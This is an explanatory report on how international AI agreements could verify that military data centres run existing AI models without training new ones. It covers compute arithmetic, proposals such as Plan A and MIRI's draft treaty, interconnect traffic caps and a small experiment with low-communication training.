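# Verifying that military computers run AI models but do not train them

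## What does it mean to limit military computers to inference?

Limiting a military computer to inference means allowing it to run existing AI models but forbidding it to train new ones. The idea comes from proposals for international agreements that would halt or slow the development of more capable AI without taking away the AI that governments, companies and the public already use. A recent example is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Semafor reported that under the plan, the United States and China would cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier AI research. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country would declare its computing infrastructure and the whole world would stop new training runs for a time, probably using something like inference-only verification, which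 is any set of measures that lets another party confirm that a group of chips runs approved models and does not train new ones. Because armed forces also use AI chips, an agreement would have to address those chips too.

### Training, inference and the chips that do both

A current AI model contains numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the computing that creates or changes these weights. A program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error in its outputs, works backwards through the model to find which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error, changes all the weights slightly, and repeats the process with the next batch. Inference is running the finished model to get outputs. For example, when an intelligence analyst pastes in a report and asks for a summary, the chips combine the text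 with the weights to produce the summary, but they don't change the weights.

Training and inference both consist of arithmetic, measured in floating point operations (FLOP). *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (Filan, 2024) describes one such operation as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. A chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second, while the size of a training run is the total over weeks or months. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) estimates that total with a common approximation of six operations per weight in use for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Inference takes about two operations per weight per token, because the chips skip the backward step. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, therefore needed roughly 2.4 trillion operations per token in training and needs about 0.8 trillion per token in use.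 This difference is modest, and training runs are large because they process so many tokens. *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, puts this model's training at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies about 16 trillion tokens at six operations per weight.

Training and inference also use the same type of arithmetic, mostly the multiplication of big tables of numbers, and an AI chip is a processor that does many of those multiplications at once. NVIDIA advertises its H100 for both uses on a single product page. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s (a variant of the H100 for the Chinese market), according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), and it serves the model to customers on H800s as well. According to DeepSeek's overview of its service, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces, all of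 the service's machines answer users at the daytime peak, and the company moves some of them to research and training at night, when demand drops.

An inspector who counts a building's chips therefore learns what they could do, but almost nothing about how they are being used. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that favours an international halt to advanced AI, concludes in its *Summary* of the verification problem that if states ban large training runs and one of them insists that its chips only do inference, the others need a way to check. Chips specialised for inference, which firms such as Groq sell, do not remove this need. MIRI notes that they would probably be inefficient at training large models, but a determined state might use them for it anyway. A chip that reliably blocked training would have to be designed for that purpose.

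### What 10,000 chips could train

Take a military site with 10,000 H100-equivalents. The unit allows comparison between sites with different chips: one H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, about 990 trillion operations a second. (NVIDIA's page prints 1,979 trillion, but that figure assumes a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the numbers. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering the data that goes into training, gives 989 trillion for ordinary dense calculation.) Chips never sustain their peak in training, since they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Suppose that the site achieves 40% of it:

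10,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Dividing that by the military site's computing speed gives about 5.3 million seconds, so the site could match the training of GPT-4 in 61 days. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives 90 to 100 days for the original training run.

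The 40% is an assumption, and the training time depends on it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the closest real case, reports 38% to 43% on as many as 16,000 H100s. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports only 21% on newer B300 chips, and at that rate the job would take nearly four months. *Deep Ignorance* reports 56% for a much smaller training job, and at that rate it would take about six weeks. The example also assumes that all 10,000 chips share one fast network, do no other work and rarely break down, and that the staff already have the data and the code. It leaves out experiments. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* points out that "training compute" means the final run alone, and developers use a good deal of compute on trials beforehand. The example also leaves out 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but double the H100's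 peak speed and so could shorten the job. DeepSeek has used that format for much of the work in training. The GPT-4 figure is a reconstruction from hardware and duration, and Epoch AI marks it as low-precision.

Newer models can also take far more compute to train than GPT-4 did. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the same military site would need more than three and a half years to do that much training. Lee estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month by December 2025. The site in the example could do about half a run a month. So 10,000 chips would not let an army match the leading AI developers. But training methods have improved since 2023, and the same 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would now produce a better model than GPT-4.

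The site could instead only serve an existing model. Generating text leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, so we assume 10% utilisation here. The 10,000 chips would then process about 1.2 million tokens a second with a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, enough for some 40,000 simultaneous conversations at 30 tokens a second each. An inspector counting the chips would get the same number in either case.

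### A claim that something did not happen

The state would have to show that no large training took place at such a site. Verification researchers use terms from computer security, calling the party that shows its compliance the prover and the party that checks the verifier, which here might be a rival state or a joint inspectorate. To show that a certain model wrote a certain answer, the prover can run the model again on the same input and compare the results. Showing that no large training took place is harder because the prover has to account for nearly everything the chips did, since any unexplained chip time could have been used for training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) outlines a proof in two steps. The prover first shows, without exposing the contents of its reported jobs, that none of them contributed to a large training run, and then shows that those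 jobs add up to the full capacity of the data centre.

The example shows roughly how complete the account must be. Ten thousand chips have 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, and a GPT-4-scale training run at 40% utilisation takes about 14.7 million of them, or 17%. If the prover could account for 90% of the chip-hours, the remaining 10% would still be enough for 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than half the compute used to train GPT-4. The last step of the proof is to argue that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this step "non-trivial" for most methods of classifying what chips do, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

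*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale computing as what thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months. Baker and colleagues warn that below that scale, methods that rely on random samples and approximations may struggle to tell a violation from statistical noise. A verifier could therefore confirm at most that military computers did no large-scale training, not that they ran only inference. This matters for armed forces because, as Baker and colleagues concede, small-scale AI may often suffice for narrow military applications.

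Sources disagree somewhat about how soon verifiers could check such a limit. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, says that verifiers could check how computing is allocated between training and inference today or in the near future. Baker and colleagues expect that a prover could circumvent the technical checks until research has progressed substantially, although whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could offer some assurance sooner. Their caution seems more appropriate for military sites, where the prover is a state with its own engineers and possibly a strong motive to evade the checks.

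### Four things to verify

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four subgoals, starting from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material. Their working paper, from the US research institute RAND, had not been formally peer reviewed when it appeared, but later technical work has adopted the division. The division depends on the difference between declared compute, meaning AI chips whose existence and location a state has reported under an agreement, and covert compute, meaning chips the state has hidden.

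| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish | At a military site under an inference-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Declared uses are accurate | The outputs in the site's records really came from the stated model and inputs |
| 1B | Declared uses comply with the rules | The stated model is an approved one, and the stated work includes no prohibited training |
| 2A | Declared clusters have no hidden uses | The stated work accounts for what the site's chips could have done |
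| 2B | No hidden clusters exist | The state has no other large stock of AI chips outside the agreement |

Inference-only verification serves 1A, 1B and 2A. Its methods, such as limiting the traffic between groups of chips or recomputing random samples of their work, all require access to chips that the verifier can find. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the link between a data centre and the outside world that captures the traffic for later checks. The design addresses 1A and 2A and supplies raw evidence for 1B, but the paper explicitly excludes 2B from its scope.

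Improving such devices would not change that, because even a perfect record of one site contains no information about an undeclared second site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes the same limit from a policy perspective. Checks on declared chips can permit inference and bar large training runs, but they cannot stop a violator from working in a small secret data centre. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls such facilities "dark compute" and treats their detection as a separate problem. Detection relies instead on intelligence work, whistleblowers and, above all, tracking chips from the factory onwards, which Scher and Thiergart consider more reliable than searching for hidden buildings.

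A verification regime is roughly as strong as its weakest subgoal. Suppose that inspectors would catch illicit training at a declared site nine times in ten but would find a hidden cluster only three times in ten. A government set on cheating would build the hidden cluster, and its risk of exposure would be three in ten, however good the equipment at the declared site. Baker and colleagues point out that a state could also combine a little unexplained computer time at declared sites with a modest hidden cluster, each too small to count as a violation. They propose setting the threshold for each subgoal lower than the threshold for the whole regime, for instance at half.

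### Inside or outside the agreement

A military exemption, meaning a treaty rule that leaves military chips outside inspection, has much the same effect as a hidden cluster. A rival may know where the site is and still have no evidence of what its chips compute, and the site in the example could train a GPT-4-scale model every two months. Inspecting military chips would close this gap, but inspectors would have to learn something about sites that states classify for good reason. Governments, as Lawfare observes, fear that others will exploit weaknesses in their military systems. Commanders would also have to rely on existing models while the threats those models must recognise keep changing. A government that still wanted new military models would have a reason to leave some chips undeclared, where inference-only checks cannot reach them. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* sees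 an especially strong need for adversarially robust verification, meaning checks that can withstand a capable opponent, where an agreement has no exemption for military AI. If states do not trust the checks, *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a last resort in which they power off or disconnect the chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. This would stop the armed forces from using those chips for inference as well as training.

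## What do current proposals say about military computers?

Two proposals describe in some detail how a halt to AI training would work: *AI 2040: Plan A* and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary from MIRI. MIRI's draft has a rule for chips that inspectors cannot check, which would cover military chips. The published accounts of Plan A only imply such a rule.

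### Plan A: all chips go to inspected sites

The AI Futures Project presents its scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at essentially everything) from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move all of them into licensed data centres ("whitesites") that the other side may audit. Controlling the supply is feasible because only a few companies design the chips (NVIDIA and Huawei) or make them (TSMC, Intel and SMIC). The two governments would order these companies to ship only to licensed customers and would send auditors to the factories. To find existing chips, they would start with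 the giant data centres, which are hard to hide, and trace the rest through sales records. *Introducing Plan A* expects this to find 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

Neither Alexander's introduction nor an unofficial *Executive summary* of the scenario gives a separate rule for military data centres. Alexander writes that all new and existing chips go to audited sites, which would include military chips, and his reasoning supports including them. He wants an agreement that is worth signing even for a government that expects its rival to cheat as hard as it can. His example is a state that hides 1.5% of its chips and uses them to train a very dangerous military AI. With a military exemption, that state could train the same model legally, without hiding anything, on as many chips as it chose to call military. So Plan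 A probably has to cover military computers to work, but a treaty would need to say so explicitly.

The pause on training is only the first phase. In July 2026, Kokotajlo described what would follow in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Data centres that serve customers would operate much as they do today, and the customers would keep their privacy. Data centres that train models would publish activity logs showing the architecture, the training methods and the techniques used to shape the model's behaviour, but they would not publish the weights. Both countries would also cap the capabilities of new models and raise the cap together.

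Under this scheme, a defence ministry that only ran existing models would look much like any other customer. A ministry that wanted to train a model would have to wait for the pause to end and then publish how it trained it. Few armed forces would accept that for a model that identifies enemy vehicles.

According to the blog post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the AI 2040 plan caps computing under "zero data retention", where the operator keeps no record of what users asked, at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million could run under a weaker, probabilistic version of that rule, and up to 100 billion with no such protection. The first cap equals only ten military sites of 10,000 chips each, and the plan intends that capacity for consumers. In a reply below the post, one of the scenario's authors said that the plan would still work with a much larger share of zero-retention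 computing. That leaves room to negotiate over classified work, although the reply was about consumer privacy, not armed forces.

The location of new chips raises a harder problem. In the scenario, each side must be able to destroy whatever the other has built since signing, in case the agreement collapses and both countries race again with far more computing power than before. China therefore builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. 80,000 Hours also mentions kill switches that the rival controls. These arrangements would be a commercial risk for a company, but they would let an army's most likely enemy capture or disable its computers in the first hours of a war. Armed forces would presumably insist on keeping their older chips at home for operations, in which case the agreement would also limit how much military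 computing could grow.

Under a stricter alternative, Plan S, existing models keep running and nobody creates new ones. An inference-only rule would then last as long as the agreement did. The *Executive summary* quotes the proposal's warning that even a well-implemented Plan S could plausibly collapse within about a decade. Whether the rule is a pause or permanent matters a good deal to a general staff, because a force can manage with frozen models for two years more easily than for fifteen.

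### MIRI's draft: verify the chips or switch them off

MIRI proposes a treaty that is closer to Plan S. States would register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which is about two ordinary servers with eight chips each. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of exactly 16 could do about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year and would need roughly a century to match the training of GPT-4. The threshold is this low because clusters can be combined. A hundred unregistered clusters of that size, linked by a fast network, could do the same training in about a year.

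Article IV of the draft sets limits on training, measured in FLOP. It allows training below those limits, so the draft is not a strict inference-only rule. Article VII, on verification, lets inspectors use measures such as bandwidth limits and allows the type of verification to vary with how sensitive a site is for national security. Where nobody can verify what the chips are doing, the state must switch them off.

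If the operator of a 10,000-chip military site refused to let inspectors see any of the site's inputs or outputs, the parties could look for a less revealing method under Article VII, perhaps a physical limit on the traffic between groups of chips. If the operator refused that too, the site would have to shut down. National-security concerns could therefore change how a site is checked but would not exempt it, and the burden would be on the state that wants to keep its chips running.

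A government could exploit this by classifying every awkward site as highly sensitive and demanding the lightest check available, and the parties would then argue about whether that check was good enough. The draft's commentary acknowledges that verification may leak sensitive information. MIRI accepts this because it considers superintelligence so dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* opens with the claim that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction, and discusses what governments should do even if the chance were "only" 10%. A reader who puts the risk much lower will find it harder to justify switching off a working command system.

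MIRI believes the proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but would become less effective as AI progresses. For example, if developers learned to train dangerous models with a tenth of the computation, a FLOP threshold would permit models it was meant to prevent.

### Data centres, weapons and mobile devices

Armed forces also run AI outside data centres, in drones, missiles, vehicles and handheld equipment. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, distinguishes data centres from weapons and mobile devices. The distinction helps the verifier of a limit on training because weapons, which are hard to inspect, would be a poor place to train a large model. Weapons are numerous and mobile, and their owners have strong reasons to keep foreigners away from them.

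Chips spread across weapons are poorly suited to training large models. As a rough example, suppose that an army has 10,000 drones, each carrying a chip with a tenth of an H100's capacity, for a total of 1,000 H100-equivalents. If engineers removed every chip and connected them all in one building, training a GPT-4-scale model at 40% utilisation would take about 20 months. The drones couldn't train such a model in the air, with only radio links between them. A treaty could therefore leave weapons uninspected without creating much of a loophole, provided that it counted any chips that were removed and pooled.

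Such a treaty would still affect weapons, because somebody has to train the models they carry. If military data centres could only do inference, a new drone would have to use an existing model, or one small enough to train below the verifier's threshold. Small models may be enough for many weapons. The treaty would then restrict the largest military models but leave much of what people usually mean by "AI weapons" unrestricted.

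### Four ways to treat military data centres

Negotiators would have roughly four options. For example, these would differ widely when applied to a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which could do one GPT-4-scale training run in 61 days.

A military exemption leaves military sites outside inspection, so a rival cannot confirm even the number of chips there. This option places the fewest demands on armed forces, but it gives governments a reason to relabel civilian chips as military.

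**Counting chips only** means that the state declares how many AI chips the site has and lets inspectors confirm the number, but keeps the chips' use secret. The count implies that this site could complete at most about six GPT-4-scale training runs a year, which is too many to be reassuring. Counting is more useful with a cap, because a force with fewer than about 1,700 H100-equivalents in total could not complete one such run in a year. Counting could therefore be enough for a country with little military computing, but not for the United States or China if either planned to run large models across its whole armed forces.

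**Inference only** means that inspectors also check that the site runs approved models and does no large-scale training. The state can keep all 10,000 chips in use, but it has to accept measures that reveal something about how the site works, and any new models have to come from somewhere else.

A **supervised training allowance** would permit a limited amount of military training under agreed checks. The limit could be a percentage of compute or a fixed budget. 80,000 Hours lists a policy for American AI companies that would reserve 80% of compute for serving customers and 20% for research and development. At the military site, 20% would be 17.5 million chip-hours a year, and a GPT-4-scale run takes 14.7 million. A percentage is therefore too loose for a large site, and a fixed budget works better. If the treaty allowed 10²⁴ FLOP a year, for example, the state could do about a twentieth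 of GPT-4's training. It would need only 80 chips running all year at 40% utilisation. It could put them in a separate room under closer supervision while the other 9,920 stayed under the inference-only rule.

| Option | What inspectors confirm | What the 10,000-chip site could still train in a year | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military exemption | Nothing | About six GPT-4-scale models, or more if the state adds chips | Rivals have to assume the worst |
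| Counting chips only | The number of chips | About six GPT-4-scale models | The bound is loose unless a cap keeps the stock small |
| Inference only | The number of chips and the absence of large-scale training | Small models that fall below the verifier's threshold | Inspectors learn something about operations, and large models go out of date |
| Supervised training allowance | The number of chips, the inference and the amount of training | Whatever the budget permits, for example 10²⁴ FLOP | The state reveals more, and the parties must agree on a budget |

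Plan A would at first allow only inference and later allow something like a supervised allowance for training, but with public training logs instead of confidential inspection. MIRI's draft combines inference-style checks with FLOP limits that permit small training runs. Neither proposal is compatible with exempting military computers or with only counting them.

A proposal designed for companies may unintentionally exempt the military. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, suggests a conditional policy called "pacing". Governments would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If that research crossed a threshold, they would offer incentives to move resources elsewhere, for example by allocating compute to inference and new applications. Such incentives suit firms that want revenue but would do little to change what a defence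 ministry computes, so a government that adopted pacing would need to decide separately about its own military chips. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate domestically first and then invite China to match it, which raises the same issue. Chinese officials would surely ask whether the domestic rules covered American military data centres.

### Could governments check it, and would they agree to it?

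Many critics of Plan A think its supporters have mistaken a political problem for a technical one, because inspectors might be able to verify what a set of chips does, but no government would let them in. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected such objections in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, and the first two are that America would never do it and that China would never do it. Kyle Corbitt, one of the critics he quotes, finds the technology more or less plausible but the politics naive. He can't see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, especially when Canada was chosen because American forces could easily reach the sites.

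Mowshowitz replies that anyone who thinks a deal is impossible should work on an alternative, and that political change tends to look hopeless until the reasons for it become compelling. This is a fair answer to people who dismiss the plan without offering an alternative, but it gives no particular reason to expect that militaries would let outsiders into their server rooms.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* more specifically criticises Plan A for explaining how each country would see what the other is doing but not how they would settle a disagreement about it. The post quotes an episode from the scenario in which a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees. The critic points out that states usually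 sign agreements to get something better than this, such as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure. Without such a procedure, the only formal remedy is for a country to destroy the other side's data centres and lose its own.

The criticism applies especially to military sites. Suppose inspectors cannot account for 15% of the chip-hours at the example site, almost enough for a GPT-4-scale run, and the operator blames faulty equipment. Better instruments might shrink the gap, but the parties would still have to decide whether the operator is lying and what should happen while they argue about it. MIRI's draft at least sets a default by requiring the state to switch off chips that nobody can verify. In the Plan A episode, the leaders have to settle the matter by telephone.

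One of Plan A's authors replied under the post that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. He thought even the loose version improved on the present situation, in which neither country can see what the other is training. The critic answered that the lack of structure would itself deter governments from signing. A senior official in Beijing or Washington would be swapping a diffuse, uncertain danger from AI for a definite one, because the rival could then cripple the country's economy at will. A government might also use that power for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for instance if it depended less on AI chips than its opponent. Likewise, an army that relied less on AI than its opponent could gain from an agreement that let each disable the other's computers.

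The critic also doubts that China would feel the need for a deal. Plan A assumes that China will fear falling behind, but the post puts the American lead in AI models at only about eight months and notes that China leads in quadcopters, mid-range drones, batteries and industrial robots, among other things. The author conceded that China would have much less reason to sign if it caught up, but added that the United States would then have more, since the side that is losing ground generally wants a deal more. That is plausible, but it also means that the leading side will be harder to convince. In military computing, that would probably be the country with more chips.

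Kokotajlo argues that an agreement is feasible because it would serve governments' own interests. He told 80,000 Hours that an American national-security official should worry about losing control of advanced AI, about a president or chief executive using it to take over the country, and about a world war that starts because other states fear being left powerless. An official who rejects two of these reasons might still accept the third. He also treats the terms as negotiable. In the scenario, the United States gives up its lead in algorithms, because research becomes public, but secures a continuing advantage in the number of chips. His preferred comparison is the alliance with the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when the two governments coordinated constantly while Soviet agents spied on the American atomic bomb project. Rivals can therefore work together closely without trust, but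 the allies had a common enemy that was already attacking one of them, and his argument depends on governments seeing AI as a similar threat before it has done comparable harm.

Plan A's authors put the chance that it or something like it happens at 5% to 20%, and MIRI says that the political will for the agreement it proposes does not yet exist. Since both openly say that adoption is improbable, it is partly unfair to accuse them of confusing what can be checked with what is likely. The better criticism is that they have worked out how to inspect chips in far more detail than how governments would bargain with each other.

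In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson, who notes that he is not a verification expert, writes that highly reliable verification seems very difficult to achieve against a determined opponent, who could leak data through unintended channels or compromise the verification equipment. He thinks it would be especially hard if a cheating state could set millions of expert-level AIs to search for weaknesses, and he proposes that AI systems everywhere should have safeguards against such work. He also points out that a state that broke the agreement could send troops to defend its data centres before the other side destroyed them. The armed forces whose computers are under inspection might therefore also be the ones who stop the inspectors.

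In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that the United States and China would always have a reason to cheat, because each could gain power by building AI somewhat more capable than the agreement allowed. Fear of AI, they said, would only make the two countries choose a lower limit, which they would then break. Another commenter replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when doing so is against their interests. The first accepted this, but said that fear determines only where governments set the limit, and that whether they keep to it depends on honour and transparency. If that is right, shared alarm about AI could produce a treaty, but each side might still expect the other to break it, most of all at military sites.

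### Talks between the United States and China

Diplomacy is at a much earlier stage than these proposals. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The next exchange is due by November. An incident channel gives officials someone to call when an AI system causes trouble across a border. Declaring compute would be a far larger step, and letting the other side inspect military data centres would be larger still. It is not yet clear whether either government intends to raise military computers in the dialogue.

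## Can limits on traffic between chips prevent training?

Chips that train a large model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. An interconnect limit, which caps how much data groups of chips may exchange, would therefore leave enough capacity for inference but make large-scale training impractically slow. A verifier could measure the amount of traffic without reading it, which makes the method attractive for classified sites.

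### Why training needs heavy traffic

Developers speed up training by running many copies of the model at once. Each copy occupies a group of chips, because a large model doesn't fit on one chip, and each group receives different examples from the same batch. The group uses its examples to calculate a gradient, which is a list with one number for each weight. Each number shows how the model's error would change if that weight changed slightly. The groups exchange their gradients and average them, then all make the same adjustment to their weights, so the copies are identical when the next step begins.

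Training creates heavy traffic between groups of chips because they exchange gradients, and a gradient contains as many numbers as the model has weights. Scher and Thiergart calculated the traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on groups of 128 H100s. At two bytes per number, the gradient is about 810 GB. Each group had to send and receive that much every 6.2 seconds, or about 131 GB a second in each direction.

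In inference, each group of chips runs its own copy of the model and answers its own users, so groups don't have to share the text they receive or produce. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a group of 128 H100s reading prompts at full speed would take in 85 KB a second, about 1.5 million times less than in training. The chips inside a group still exchange a lot of data, since each holds only part of the model. An interconnect limit therefore has to leave the links within a group fast and restrict only the traffic that enters or leaves it.

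*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) gives a newer estimate of the traffic that training and inference need. It considers DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, whose gradient takes up about 1.3 TB. If a training step lasts ten seconds, a node (here, a group of chips that holds one copy of the model) has to send and receive more than 10¹¹ bytes a second. For inference, the paper assumes a node of 72 chips that each process 10,000 tokens a second, at two bytes per token, which comes to about 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes a second. The paper describes these figures as imprecise, but they differ by a factor of about 100,000, which leaves a lot of room for error.

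### From fixed sets to capped networks

In 2024, Kulp and colleagues proposed an early version of the idea, the "Fixed Set". Manufacturers would build chips into small groups with fast links inside each group and no easy way to connect one group to another. This would have worked only for new chips. Later that year, Scher and Thiergart adapted it to chips already in use by changing the network equipment between groups. A physical switch would allow either a normal connection of about 400 gigabits a second or a restricted one of 1 megabit a second, and inspectors would check its position with visits and cameras.

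A state can also undo a change to its network equipment. Scher and Thiergart point out that this gives governments an easy way out of a treaty. An army might be more willing to accept a restriction it could reverse in an emergency, but its rival would have to plan for the site to resume training soon after the inspectors left.

AI data centres usually have two networks. A fast one carries gradients between racks (cabinets of servers) during training, and a second one carries prompts, answers and model files. Plan A would physically remove the first. Most inference could continue if engineers kept the working data for each conversation within a single rack. But the second network is also fast. According to Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, a 400-gigabit link, a common type between racks, carries about 50 GB a second. Designers of these limits therefore want to cap the second network's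 traffic too.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each update takes one byte per weight, or 1 TB in total. If a group of chips is capped at sending 10 MB a second, it needs 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to send the update. If a training step normally takes ten seconds, the cap slows training by a factor of 10,000, so a three-month run would take about 2,500 years.

Designers disagree about how tight the cap should be. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from Lucid Computing, which is developing such a system, recommends 1 gigabit a second for each rack of 72 chips. That is 1,000 times Scher and Thiergart's cap for 128 H100s.

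| Limit on each group | Source of the figure | Time to send a 1 TB update |
|---|---|---|
| 125 KB a second | Scher and Thiergart | 93 days |
| 1 MB a second | Sarbakysh and Moskvin, for a small test cluster | 12 days |
| 10 MB a second | The example above | 28 hours |
| 125 MB a second | Lucid Computing | 2.2 hours |
| 50 GB a second | One 400-gigabit link without a cap | 20 seconds |

The figures differ partly because newer chips process more text. Lucid Computing estimates that a modern rack working at full speed could take in 5 to 6 MB of text traffic a second, including overhead. Scher and Thiergart's cap would leave most of that rack idle. Even 1 MB a second is below the 1.4 MB a second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate for a node of 72 chips. A treaty would therefore need a separate cap for each type of rack, and its parties would have to revise those caps as chips improved.

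Lucid Computing compensates for its looser cap in two ways. Each rack would have only enough memory to serve an approved model, which is far less than it would need to train a much larger one. A router agreed by both sides would send requests to racks at random, so that the racks could not easily cooperate on a single job. The company estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as long. But an AI model produced this estimate, and according to the design brief, nobody has yet built the system or tried to defeat it. The company also concedes that its guarantees are weaker for models below today's largest size. This is a significant gap for a military agreement because a defence ministry could want to train a new model of GPT-4's size on its own data.

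### An experiment with four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Scher supervised the project, so it was not an independent test of his earlier proposal. A 100-gigabit link connected the servers, and each had two A100s, the generation of NVIDIA chip before the H100. A small program on each server counted the data going in and out and reported the count every 15 seconds. The researchers averaged the readings over five minutes.

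The training workloads were fine-tuning (further training) of two existing language models, Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller Mixtral model that uses only some of its weights for each token. The inference workloads were Llama 2 70B answering text requests, Stable Diffusion XL generating 1,024-by-1,024-pixel images, and Wan2.2 generating five-second videos.

| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
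|---|---|
| Ordinary training | About 1 GB a second in one comparison, 2 to 3 GB in others |
| Text generation | About 10 KB a second on average |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 KB a second, at one request every two seconds |
| Video generation | Below 1 MB a second, with long gaps between bursts |

Training produced at least 100,000 times as much traffic as text generation. Of the three inference workloads, image generation came closest to the limit of 1 MB a second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed for this cluster. Video generation produced less traffic because it takes so much computing that the chips produce clips slowly. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also set an alert for any total above 2 GB in an hour, which is more reliable than watching the speed from moment to moment.

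The researchers did not enforce the limit of 1 MB a second during these runs. They concluded from the measurements that a hard cap would keep training from finishing in a reasonable time, and the arithmetic supports this. One ordinary training run moved over 10 TB, which would take nearly four months at 1 MB a second, compared with about an hour and a half at 2 GB a second.

Loading the model was the one part of legitimate inference that exceeded the limit, because a server has to receive the weights before it can answer anything. Llama 2 70B is 140 GB at two bytes per weight and would need 39 hours to load at 1 MB a second. Under Scher and Thiergart's tighter cap, Llama 3.1 405B would need about 75 days. They suggest allowing full speed for a short period, perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that a server the verifier trusts could hold the new weights, confirm that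 they belong to an approved model, and pass them on quickly. The trusted server seems better for armed forces. A commander who needs a different model during an operation can't wait two days for it, and a verifier has little reason to accept regular periods of unrestricted, unchecked traffic.

A more basic weakness of the monitoring program is that it runs on the prover's own computers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version "trivially spoofable", since whoever controls the servers also controls the readings. A treaty would need separate equipment that the prover cannot secretly alter. They report that Amodo Design, an engineering company, built a prototype of this kind in 2026. It uses a data processing unit, a small programmable computer that handles network traffic, to limit the bandwidth of each tray (a removable shelf of chips within a rack). Sarbakysh and Moskvin treat the prototype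 as a success, but give no measurements from it and do not say whether anyone tried to defeat it. The prototype is evidence that engineers can put the limit in separate hardware, but not that the hardware would withstand a state's attempts to defeat it.

Rival states would also have to agree on who makes the device that limits traffic. Lucid Computing suggests installing two in series, one made by each state. Traffic would have to pass through both, so the stricter limit would apply and neither state would have to trust the other's equipment.

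### Training with less communication

Developers have found ways to train with much less traffic, originally so they could spread training across computers in different places. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps without exchanging data with the others. The groups then share the accumulated changes to their weights, average them and continue.

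Sarbakysh and Moskvin used DiLoCo to imitate a prover trying to avoid detection. Two servers each trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B and exchanged weight changes only once every 500 steps. This cut traffic between the servers from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, and training still made progress. Instead of a steady 2 GB a second, the servers exchanged nothing between occasional spikes of 150 to 200 MB a second. The researchers' alert easily detected the spikes, because text generation in the same cluster averaged only 10 KB a second.

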